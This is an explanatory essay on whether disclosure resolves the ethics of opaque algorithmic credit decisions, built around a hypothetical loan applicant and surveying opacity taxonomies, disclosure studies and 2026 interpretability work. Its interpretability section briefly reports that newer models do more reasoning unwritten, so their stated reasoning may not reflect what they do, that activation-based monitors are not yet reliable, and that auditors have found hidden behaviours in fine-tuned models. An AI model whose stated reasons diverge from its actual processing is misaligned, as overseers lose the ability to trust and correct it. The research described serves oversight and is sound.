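# Algorithmic Opacity and Whether Informing Stakeholders Resolves Its Ethical Problems

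## What opacity and disclosure are

Algorithmic opacity is the condition in which people cannot find out, or cannot understand, what they need to know about software that helps make decisions about them. These decisions may concern loans, job interviews, welfare payments or prison sentences. The software, called an algorithmic decision system, often contains a statistical model fitted to records of past cases. A common response to opacity is disclosure, which can range from a short notice to releasing the source code, but people disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Lending illustrates this disagreement well because lenders have scored applicants by formula since the 1960s, and US law has required them to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s.

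In *Data Access and AI Explainability*, Pasquale (2025) invents a loan applicant, Alice, to show what can happen behind an unexplained refusal. Alice asks for a loan, the lender's software classes her as a likely defaulter, and the lender turns her down without saying why.

### How a lender scores an applicant

Older credit scores were simple enough to check by hand. In one scheme that Pasquale describes, every applicant starts with 800 points and loses 25 for each late payment or credit inquiry. Machine learning replaces these hand-set points with numbers that a computer calculates from past loans. The lender collects records of earlier borrowers, turns each fact about them, such as income or missed payments, into a number called a feature, and notes how each loan ended. A training procedure then adjusts the model until it predicts those outcomes from the features as closely as possible.

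For a new applicant with features x, the trained model returns a probability of default, p(x), and the lender refuses anyone whose p(x) is above a threshold. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $900. Lending is then profitable on average only when 100 × (1 − p(x)) is greater than 900 × p(x), that is, when p(x) is below 10%, so the lender sets the threshold at 10%. The lender, not the model, sets this threshold, based on its costs and appetite for risk. The lender also chooses what the model should predict. Pasquale points out that a borrower who pays a lot in interest and late fees may be more profitable than most others even if she eventually defaults, so a model trained to predict profit may favour different people from one trained to predict repayment.

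Alice's lender uses a more elaborate system. It trained its models on 500 data points about each of 100,000 people, of whom 80,000 had repaid on time, 10,000 had paid late and 10,000 had defaulted. The data points cover websites visited, groceries, music playlists, voting and arrests. The lender could find only 450 of them for Alice, and it filled in the other 50 using data from people in its training set who lived within ten miles of her. It also discarded a record of fifty visits to the *New York Times* website in one day, because a data scientist had programmed the software to treat any count above forty as a browser fault. Five models then compared her with the three groups. Four put her with the reliable payers and one put her with the defaulters. The lender's threshold was a rule in its internal guidance that ruled out credit for anyone whom even one model put with the defaulters.

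Pasquale concedes that most lenders have been cautious about data as odd as this, but the number of inputs is realistic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, examined car lenders and found models with more than a thousand input variables, many of them new to credit scoring (*Supervisory Highlights*, 2025).

### Opaque to whom, and for what

Whether the refusal of Alice's application is opaque depends on who is asking and why. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define transparency as a state of affairs in which relevant and understandable information about some X is available and accessible to an audience A and sufficient for A's purpose P. Opacity is then the state in which a given person cannot learn or understand what they need to know for a given purpose. Let X be the refusal, A be Alice,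 and P be finding out what to change before she applies again. A sentence or two about her debts might be enough. If P is finding out whether the lender treats Black and white applicants alike, those sentences won't help, because that requires the results of thousands of applications. If A is a statistician at a regulator, a spreadsheet that Alice can't understand may be enough.

The definition contains several conditions, and any of them can fail while the others are met. The information must exist, and a lender that never tested its model by race has no results to release. The audience must have access to the information, which a claim of trade secrecy can prevent, and must be able to find it, which is hard if it is in a footnote to a long report. They must also understand it, and it must answer their question.

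Philosophers differ on what makes something opaque. Paul Humphreys, whose work Hayes and colleagues discuss, calls a process opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Claus Beisbart calls a thing opaque to the extent that it is hard to know and understand. If the lender posts Alice a letter that clearly explains its decision and she throws it away unread, the decision stays opaque to her on Humphreys's definition but not on Beisbart's. Hayes and colleagues largely follow Beisbart, whose definition puts the focus on the barriers to understanding (secrecy, lack of technical training, the complexity of the model) rather than on what a particular person knows.

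Disclosure is the act of giving information about a system to someone outside the group that runs it. A lender can disclose a great deal and still leave Alice understanding no more than before, by giving her more documents than she can read. A leak can also create transparency against the lender's will.

Alice is the decision subject, the person the system makes a decision about. She needs to know that software was used and what data went into it. What else she needs to know depends on her aim. She may want recourse, which means changing her own circumstances to get a better decision next time. For that, she needs to know what counted against her and what she could change. Contestation means showing that the decision was wrong so that the lender overturns it, and it requires her to see the errors.

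She is one of several stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the system. The lender is the deployer, and its staff need to know how far they can rely on the score and for which applicants it tends to be wrong. If another firm developed the model, that firm needs to hear about failures in use, which it may never see for itself. To tell whether the lender obeys the law, regulators need approval and error rates by group and a way to check the reasons that applicants receive. The public needs enough information to judge whether lenders should use such systems. Competitors are interested too, but mostly in ways that give the lender a reason to keep the model secret, since a rival who learns how it works can copy it.

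### Forms of disclosure

The least a lender can do is give notice that it uses such a system. Colorado passed a law in May 2026 that requires clear notice when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision about a person. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the company xAI delays it. Alice would learn from a bare notice that a machine was involved, but not how.

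An explanation of an individual decision is an account of what caused it. Pasquale imagines four letters that a lender might send Alice about her rejected loan application. The first tells her only that the lender consulted public and private records and used machine learning. The second adds the types of record, the number of models, and the fact that the lender attributed some data points to her. The third lists every record and reveals that just one of the five models led to her rejection. Only the fourth describes how the lender cleaned the data and which factors counted: too many "unserious" websites, too much processed food, and no vote in the last three elections. Alice would need that fourth letter to discover that the lender had deleted her fifty visits to a newspaper and then marked her down for not reading serious websites. The letter would still not justify the decision, because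 nothing in it shows that her voting record bears on whether she would repay.

When a model is complicated, lenders often produce such reasons through post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method probes or approximates the model after it has made a decision. That method can be wrong about the model. CFPB examiners found that car lenders had not validated the accuracy of their method for selecting the reasons in refusal letters. Another form of explanation, the counterfactual explanation, states a change in Alice's data that would have changed the outcome, such as savings 5% higher.

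Published audits and documentation cover the system as a whole. A lender might publish the model's purpose, its reasons for thinking that purpose worthwhile, and performance figures such as accuracy and each group's false positive and false negative rates. This information can reveal a pattern that no single letter would, but Alice cannot learn from it whether the lender got her case wrong.

The source code, which some campaigners ask for, is only part of what decides a case in a machine-learning system. The fitted numbers and the training data also matter, and they are usually stored in separate files. A programmer who read the code of Alice's lender might well find the cut-off at forty website visits, but the rule that one bad prediction out of five is enough to reject an application came from an internal guidance document.

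Confidential access gives a regulator or auditor the model and the data while the public sees neither. CFPB examiners used such access to review credit card lenders' models and found, through statistical analysis, worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. They then used open-source tools to build alternatives. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predicted about as well. An applicant could not have done this analysis with only a refusal letter. The public learned only the outline of this work, without the lenders' names. The results of such access also depend on what the regulator looks for. The CFPB has since stopped using disparate impact, the legal theory that covers neutral-looking practices with unequal effects, in its supervision of lenders. Its revised credit rule, in force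 since 21 July 2026, excludes any liability on that ground, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains.

### The wrongs that opacity causes or hides

The simplest complaint is that errors go undetected. In the early 2010s the US Federal Trade Commission examined a large sample of credit reports and found errors in at least 20% of them. By Pasquale's figures, about one consumer in twenty had a maximum score change of more than 25 points after correction. Consumers had a legal right to inspect those files, but Alice cannot see the fifty data points that her lender guessed from her neighbours.

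Opacity can also hide discrimination. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) alleged that the lender Earnest had fed its model the average default rate at each applicant's college. It alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white ones to lose out, that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects, and that the company had sent inaccurate refusal notices. Earnest paid the settlement and agreed to drop the variable. A refused student who knew only her own case would have had little chance of spotting the pattern.

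A third complaint is that opacity reduces people's control over their own lives. If Alice does not know that her grocery purchases affect the lender's decision, she can neither change what she buys nor object that her purchases are none of the lender's business. Telling her would remove the ignorance but might cause other harm. Pasquale worries that people will drop their poorer friends on social media for fear that the association will hurt their credit. Another complaint is that opacity gives the lender unaccountable power, because the lender picks the data, the models and the rule for combining them, and outsiders cannot hold it to account for choices they cannot see.

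Opacity hides error and discrimination, which exist whether or not anyone can see them. Informing people reveals these wrongs but doesn't remove them. Loss of control is different because not knowing the rules is part of the harm, so information might directly remove some of the wrong.

### The sufficiency claim

The sufficiency claim holds that informing stakeholders is enough to resolve the ethical problems that opacity creates. It is easy to confuse with the claim that disclosure is necessary to resolve them, or with the more modest claim that disclosure helps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, makes a weaker claim in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026). It says that limiting the risk of harm "begins, but doesn't end, with meaningful transparency", and also asks for due process and impact assessments. Hayes and colleagues think that transparency about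 harm is indispensable, but deny that complete transparency of the algorithm is always necessary or sufficient.

Legislators have sometimes come closer to the strong claim. Colorado's new law replaces one from 2024 that would have required companies to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the replacement as a disclosure-based approach, but the new law also lets people correct inaccurate data and request human review after an adverse outcome, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

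The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If a lender published everything and kept discriminating, that would refute the claim that disclosure is sufficient, but not the claim that it is necessary. If a regulator privately ordered a lender to adopt a fairer model and no applicant heard about it, that would show that applicants don't need to know, although someone outside the lender had to know.

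The sufficiency claim also risks being true by definition. If transparency is information that suffices for a purpose, and the purpose is to get the wrong put right, then disclosure that left the wrong in place would not count as transparency. Hayes and colleagues avoid this by choosing a purpose that concerns knowledge. They define "moral transparency" as information sufficient to give an account of how a system supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals. Whether people who can give such an account also manage to change the system is then an empirical question.

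### From disclosure to changed conduct

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied how information leads to change in an older field, laws that force organisations to publish facts about their products and practices. They describe an "action cycle" in which an organisation releases information, users take it in and act differently, and the organisation notices and changes its own conduct. For Alice, this takes five steps: someone must disclose the information, she must find it, understand it and act on it, and the lender must change something in response. If four in five cases got through each step, only about a third would reach the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

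The book's best example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, where managers have had to post a grade from A to C in the window since 1998. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the information being "embedded" in decisions, meaning that it is valuable, fits the way people already choose, and is easy to understand. Of the eight US policies they compared in detail, only the restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting were highly embedded in the decisions of both users and organisations.

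Some of the less successful policies look more like Alice's situation. US employers must provide data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but in one study workers understood only about 60% of the content, and a worker who understands all of it may still be unable to change jobs or persuade a manager to use something else. Everyone understands a notice of a plant closure, but it arrives sixty days ahead, long after the employer has decided. Disclosure can also backfire. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) warn that hospitals that must report some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients.

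Mortgage lending is the closest match. US lenders have had to disclose data on their mortgages since 1975, to reduce discrimination. Few applicants look at the data when they choose a lender, but community groups and federal regulators use it. Banks are most sensitive to it when they want to merge, because they must then show that they comply with community lending requirements. The disclosure therefore works mainly through people other than the applicant, at a time when they have some leverage over the bank. Alice has no leverage, because a lender that has already refused her loses no business it wanted when she goes elsewhere, whereas a restaurant loses money when diners read its grade and walk past. To get an answer from the lender, she would need a right to correction or review, or an ally that could put pressure on it, such as a regulator, a court or a campaign group.

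## The kinds of opacity and what disclosure can do about each

Alice may fail to understand her loan refusal because the lender keeps its model secret, because she has no training in statistics, or because the model combines her data in a way that nobody could easily follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these causes in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), and later writers have mostly built on her list or argued with it. Her distinction matters to the sufficiency claim because publishing a model ends secrecy but may do nothing about the other causes.

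### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch

A company may hide its model to protect it from rivals, to avoid scrutiny, or to prevent gaming, in which people change their data or behaviour to get a favourable decision they do not merit. Preventing gaming is sometimes a good reason for secrecy. A spammer who knew which words a filter penalised would stop using them. A lender can make the same argument about its credit model. Companies have also defended secrecy in court by claiming that their models are trade secrets.

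Opacity can come from the audience's lack of technical skill. Most people are not trained to read code, so if a lender posted its entire system online, most applicants would understand it no better unless a statistician explained the files to them.

Burrell's remaining cause of opacity is a mismatch between how a learned model works at the scale of a real task and how people reason. She illustrates it with a spam filter and a handwritten-digit recogniser, both of the kind students build in introductory courses.

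The spam filter ignores the order of the words in an email and adds up a learned weight for each word it finds. Suppose "click" has a weight of 0.5, "guarantee" 0.4 and "meeting" −0.6, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 0.7. An email with "click" and "guarantee" scores 0.9, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.3, so the email gets through. Anyone can follow this sum, but people recognise spam by its genre, such as the stranger who needs help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, and nothing in the filter corresponds to a stranger, a fortune or a con. A full list of weights would show what the filter does, but none of the reasons a person would give for calling the message a scam.

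The digit recogniser is a neural network. A small teaching version starts from an image of 20 × 20 pixels, or 400 numbers x₁ to x₄₀₀. Each of 25 intermediate units, or neurons, multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

hⱼ = σ(bⱼ + w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + w₄₀₀ⱼx₄₀₀)

Ten output units, one for each digit, combine the 25 values of h in the same way, and the network predicts the digit whose unit has the highest output. The network has 401 × 25 + 26 × 10 = 10,285 learned numbers in total.

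If the owner publishes everything, a student can read the short training code, but it contains no rule for telling a 3 from an 8. That rule is in the 10,285 numbers. Using them, a patient reader could do the 10,250 multiplications for one image by hand and get the same answer as the computer. She would confirm that the network outputs a 3 but still not know why. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar. Burrell points out that the network does not divide the task into steps like these, and pictures of what each intermediate unit responds to mostly show patches of light and dark that don't match any stroke a person would name.

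Lending models are larger. A model with a thousand variables, like those CFPB examiners found at car lenders, has 499,500 pairs of variables, and machine learning can make the effect of any variable depend on the values of others.

### Later distinctions

Humphreys had already defined a stronger condition than the ordinary opacity described earlier. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if, given that person's nature, they could never know all the elements that matter. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. A person can escape ordinary opacity by learning, since it holds only at a particular time, but no amount of information removes essential opacity. The word "all" is a weakness in the definition, because a model with billions of weights is essentially opaque even to the engineers who trained it, yet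 they may know enough to fix a fault in it.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks for less. She separates transparency of the algorithm, of its realisation in code, and of the way that code runs on particular hardware and data, so that people can seek whichever is most useful for their task. In Alice's case, the rule that one bad verdict out of five means refusal belongs to the algorithm. The cut-off at forty website visits is a detail of the code. The software guessed 50 of her data points during one particular run, and she could read every line of the lender's code without discovering this. To find out, she needs a log of her own case, which the lender may not have kept.

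Machine learning complicates Creel's top level because there are two procedures to understand, the one that trains the model and the one that the trained model carries out. The philosopher Florian Boge gives opacity two dimensions. How-opacity concerns the way a neural network changes in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned. His claim that what-opacity is unique to deep neural networks seems too strong. A credit model that averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees is not a neural network, but it is just as hard to say what it has learned.

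Training presents its own difficulty, which *The Opacity of Descent* (2026) describes as essential opacity. Researchers design a network's structure and its measure of error with some idea of what they are doing. They then run stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. According to the paper, they cannot foresee what kind of solution this procedure will find, and they understand the learned features only afterwards. If that is right, a lender that writes its public description of a model before training can describe its intentions but not which features the model will rely on.

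Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints that Burrell's mismatch combines. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and interdependent that nobody can inspect them in practice. It is nonintuitive when people can see the rule but not why it should hold. The digit recogniser is inscrutable, but the spam filter is not, since anyone can read its weights one by one, though some may look senseless. The lender's rule about missed elections is nonintuitive even once Alice knows of it. Selbst and Barocas think that explaining why such a rule should hold requires a record of how and why the developers built the model as they did, which a description of the model's workings does not contain.

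In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine object to the common assumption that simple models are transparent and neural networks are opaque. Neuroscientists who study vision often regard neural networks as more transparent than simple models, because a network can show how brain-like machinery might produce sight. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither describes the mechanism.

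Facchini and Termine's own scheme has three branches. One is access opacity, the difficulty of obtaining or understanding the parts of the system: the training data, the training procedure and the finished model. It has the three causes Burrell identifies, but Facchini and Termine add detail about the data. A developer may withhold the data, there may be too much of it to check, or the system may have learned in an open setting such as the web, where nobody can reconstruct what influenced it. The developer may also have converted the data irreversibly into features, in which case Alice could receive her own file and be unable to tell that it described her.

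Semantic opacity arises when the numbers inside a model have no meaning that a person can use. Training adjusts the weights in a neural network to reduce error, and a weight need not stand for anything.

Link opacity is a gap between the model and the world. A model can predict an outcome accurately without showing what causes it. Facchini and Termine borrow a ladder of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what if I see x, what if I do x, and what if I had done x? Answering the first takes only past records, while answering the others also takes assumptions about causes. Suppose that people who vote repay more often only because people with a settled address are more likely to do both. A lender could truthfully give Alice the counterfactual explanation that the model would have accepted her if she had voted. She might then vote and get her loan, but she would be no more likely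 to repay it. Facchini and Termine attribute the gap to a lack of imagination in learning systems. AI research has since made that hard to maintain as a general claim, but it still fairly describes a credit model fitted to old loan records.

These schemes overlap considerably. Burrell's mismatch category includes the inscrutability of Selbst and Barocas, most of Boge's what-opacity, and the semantic opacity of Facchini and Termine. Nonintuitive rules and link opacity both concern the relation between the model and the world, which Burrell's list hardly covers.

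The main disagreement is over how much a person has to know. Humphreys requires knowledge of all the relevant elements, so disclosure about a large model cannot succeed. Creel, like Facchini and Termine, requires only what the task needs, and Hayes and colleagues take a similar view. The task-based standard is more useful for judging disclosure, because disclosure can either meet it or fall short. Facchini and Termine object that Burrell and Creel concentrate on the inner workings of systems and neglect people outside computer science. This is only partly fair, since the lack of skill Burrell describes concerns the audience, and Creel ties transparency to a task.

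### What each cause would need

Burrell suggested remedies for each cause: outside auditors for secrecy, wider technical education for lack of skill, and, for the mismatch, simpler models or a decision not to use machine learning where the stakes are too high. The table applies the longer list of causes to a refused applicant like Alice.

| Why the refusal is opaque | What disclosure would remove | What it would leave | Who else would have to act |
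|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Her ignorance of which data, models and rules the lender used, if it tells the truth and leaves nothing out | Whatever she cannot understand in the material | Lawmakers or a court, to compel release; a regulator, to check it |
| Lack of skill | A great deal if the lender writes a plain letter, almost nothing if it sends technical files | Her dependence on whoever wrote the letter | An adviser, journalist or regulator who can read the files |
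| Mismatch with human reasoning | Doubt about which procedure and weights produced the score | The lack of any account she could follow of how 500 data points combined | The lender, by using a simpler model; researchers, by building better tools |
| A rule that defies intuition | Doubt about which factors counted | The question of why those factors should count | The lender, to justify or drop them; lawmakers, to decide which are allowed |
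| No knowledge of causes | Doubt about which changes would alter the model's output | Doubt about whether those changes would make her likelier to repay | The lender or researchers, to run trials or collect other data |
| No record of the run | Errors in her own file, if a log exists | Everything about the run, if there is no log | The lender, to keep logs; a regulator, to require them |

Secrecy is the only cause in the table that disclosure removes almost by definition, though someone still has to check that the lender has told the truth. Where logs or causal knowledge are missing, the information does not exist, so a duty to disclose would achieve nothing without a duty to find out. Alice may know everything the lender knows about the unintuitive rule and still be right to object, because her complaint is about the rule itself. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*,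 warn more generally against assuming that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it.

The causes also interact. An auditor cannot study a mismatch without access to the model, so secrecy prevents work on most of the other problems, though confidential access would be enough for that work. A plain letter can help Alice with her lack of skill, but if the model is inscrutable, whoever writes the letter has to simplify, and Alice cannot tell a fair simplification from a misleading one.

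These arguments rest on definitions, invented applicants and toy models, which can refute a universal claim. For example, a single digit recogniser that people cannot understand, even though its owner has published everything about it, shows that publication does not always produce understanding. Conceptual analysis can also show that two problems are distinct by describing a case that has one without the other. But it cannot measure how many refused applicants are hindered by secrecy and how many by their own lack of training, or show that a mismatch will last, because that depends partly on what tools people invent.

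### Whether the mismatch is permanent

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. It has moved quickly in 2026, mostly on large language models, which predict and generate text. These models contain millions of neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. For years, trying to understand a model by finding out what each neuron does looked hopeless, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

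The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers responded by training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the network in more readable units. An explanation obtained this way describes the approximation rather than the network itself, so it has the same weakness as any post-hoc explanation.

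In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. He now attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1 to faults in its design and to weak tools. In a version with ordinary design improvements, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started, which used older tools on a different model, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

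Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included. Other groups have found similar results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. If that result holds up, the substitute model may be unnecessary.

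In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done on a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They switched neurons off, or moved their outputs to other layers, and watched what changed. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron fires did not mention John. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

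Goodfire's technical study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well short descriptions of neurons identify the text that activates them. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model given that description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in a Qwen model's specialised sub-networks, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons mix meanings.

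So the units of a large network may be far more readable than Burrell's digit recogniser suggested. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word or word fragment, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Someone with a good label for every neuron would still have to follow many more of them at once in the larger models.

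Other critics doubt that much has changed. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can probably both be roughly right, because a person can know what each part does without knowing how millions of parts combine to produce an answer.

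The large laboratories have meanwhile become less ambitious about complete understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic a year later, towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. This is partly because a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. A lender that asked such a model to assess applicants and state its reasons could not assume that those reasons had determined the assessments.

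Partial methods are doing better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn another's activations into a written description and a third to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. The descriptions revealed user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. A regulator would want this kind of information about a lender's model. But the training directly rewards only accurate rebuilding, not faithful explanation. Lindsey says tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

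In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) got useful but uneven results using only neurons. The neurons they chose as detectors generally found harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training.

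People may also be able to narrow the mismatch by learning a system's concepts. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters study concepts from the chess system AlphaZero by solving board positions, with no verbal explanation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the grandmasters got better at the puzzles and that their comments suggested some grasp of the ideas, although it was hard to judge how complete it was. They were some of the best players in the world and were willing to study, which puts them in a very different position from an applicant with a refusal letter.

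The evidence from 2026 therefore makes it hard to call the mismatch permanent, at least for the meaning of individual neurons. There has been less progress on the number of parts a person would have to follow at once. Little of the evidence applies directly to credit models built from decision trees, which have no neurons. Where a lender does use a neural network, these methods require access to its weights, which Alice is unlikely to have.

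## Philosophical arguments for and against a right to an explanation

Better tools for interpreting a model would help Alice only if someone used them on her case and told her the result, and a lender that can explain a refusal may still prefer not to. Several philosophers therefore argue that people in her position have a moral right to an explanation, and that the lender has a duty to give one. Lawyers disagree about whether European data protection law already creates such a right, but the moral question does not depend on the answer. If the moral right exists, it is a reason to create a legal right where there is none.

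### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the most developed argument for such a right. She opens with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without ever being told the charge. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

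The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People who are subject to hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
3. Opacity threatens that interest.
4. Explanations of an institution's rules protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
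5. Institutions can give these explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. Therefore, people subject to such institutions have a right to these explanations.

The first premise comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that rights limit what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. The burden a right imposes is tolerable if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject it. Anyone making the argument therefore has to weigh, for example, a lender's complaint about the expense of writing explanations against an applicant's complaint about living without them.

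Informed self-advocacy is a group of abilities that includes representation, agency and accountability. Representation means having one's interests and values taken into account, for example by having a say in the rules. Agency means being able to plan how to satisfy the rules, and accountability means being able to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Alice needs agency for recourse and accountability for contestation. Representation goes further than either, because it would let her argue that lenders should not look at anyone's groceries.

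Vredenburgh thinks these abilities matter so much in hierarchies because the people at the top can impose rules and penalties on others, often without knowing what they need. She calls an institution non-voluntary if it has coercive power that people cannot avoid, as courts do, or if it distributes goods so important that people cannot realistically opt out. Credit can be such a good where people need loans to buy a home or pay for college. Punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the rules, and a competition is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to meet its criteria.

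The third premise is the least controversial, because people can hardly follow, challenge or help write rules they do not know. Bureaucracies were opaque long before they had computers, and Vredenburgh's right applies to them too. Software adds new ways to keep people uninformed, such as when a gig-work platform automatically removes workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

### What the lender would have to explain

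Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. The first, which she calls normative, states the relevant rules and the main reasons for them. This is closer to a justification than to an account of what caused an output. Alice's lender would have to tell her that it rejects any applicant whom even one of its five models classifies as a defaulter, and explain why it thinks this is a good rule.

Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the reasons for rules as well as the rules themselves. Vredenburgh's example is the US Federal Communications Commission, which asked for public comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality. If the commission had asked only whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider in answering it. A short statement of the commission's reasons would have given them something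 to agree or disagree with.

The second kind of explanation is causal. It combines the rules with general facts about what produces the outcome the institution cares about, such as what makes people repay loans. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it would show Alice if voting had no effect on whether she would repay. Vredenburgh adds that causal explanations discourage gaming because they encourage people to change what affects the outcome.

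Lenders may struggle to supply causal explanations because their records show which borrowers repaid, but not why. Vredenburgh accepts that producing such explanations "requires doing social science" and treats the burden as tolerable without estimating it. Alice could also follow good causal advice, become a safer borrower, and still be refused a loan by a lender whose model gives voters higher scores, though knowing that rule would give her grounds to object to it.

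The fourth premise requires explanations to do better than other information, and the case of Kyle Behm seems to count against it. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but knowing his score was enough to start a complaint.

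Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is a doubtful use of it. She needs to know the employer's reason before she can see what is wrong with it. This is a fair point about laypeople, but Behm had expert help that others lacked, so the case supports a right to an adviser at least as well as a right to an explanation, and Vredenburgh ends up asking for both.

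### Whether a useful explanation is affordable

People can use an explanation only if it is both true and intelligible, but these aims conflict. A full account of how Alice's lender combined 500 data points would be useless to anyone but an expert, while a simple one might leave out the factors that decided her case. The lender could tailor an explanation to each applicant, but it would then have to record every detail of its decisions and collect even more data about the people it refuses. The fifth premise therefore seems to fail because the explanations either do not work or require too much record-keeping and data collection.

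Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people only a high-level description of the rules and free access to experts who can help them use it. In Creel's terms, this is transparency of the algorithm, but not of the code or of a particular run. If the lender uses a neural network, it can train a simpler model with explicit rules to imitate the network, and check that their outputs match on new cases. It can then keep using the neural network to make decisions and use the simpler model to explain them.

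If a simple model agrees with the complex one on 95 of every 100 applicants, its explanations would be false for the other five, and none of them could tell. High-level rules also leave out the details Alice most needs, such as the deleted newspaper visits and the guessed data points.

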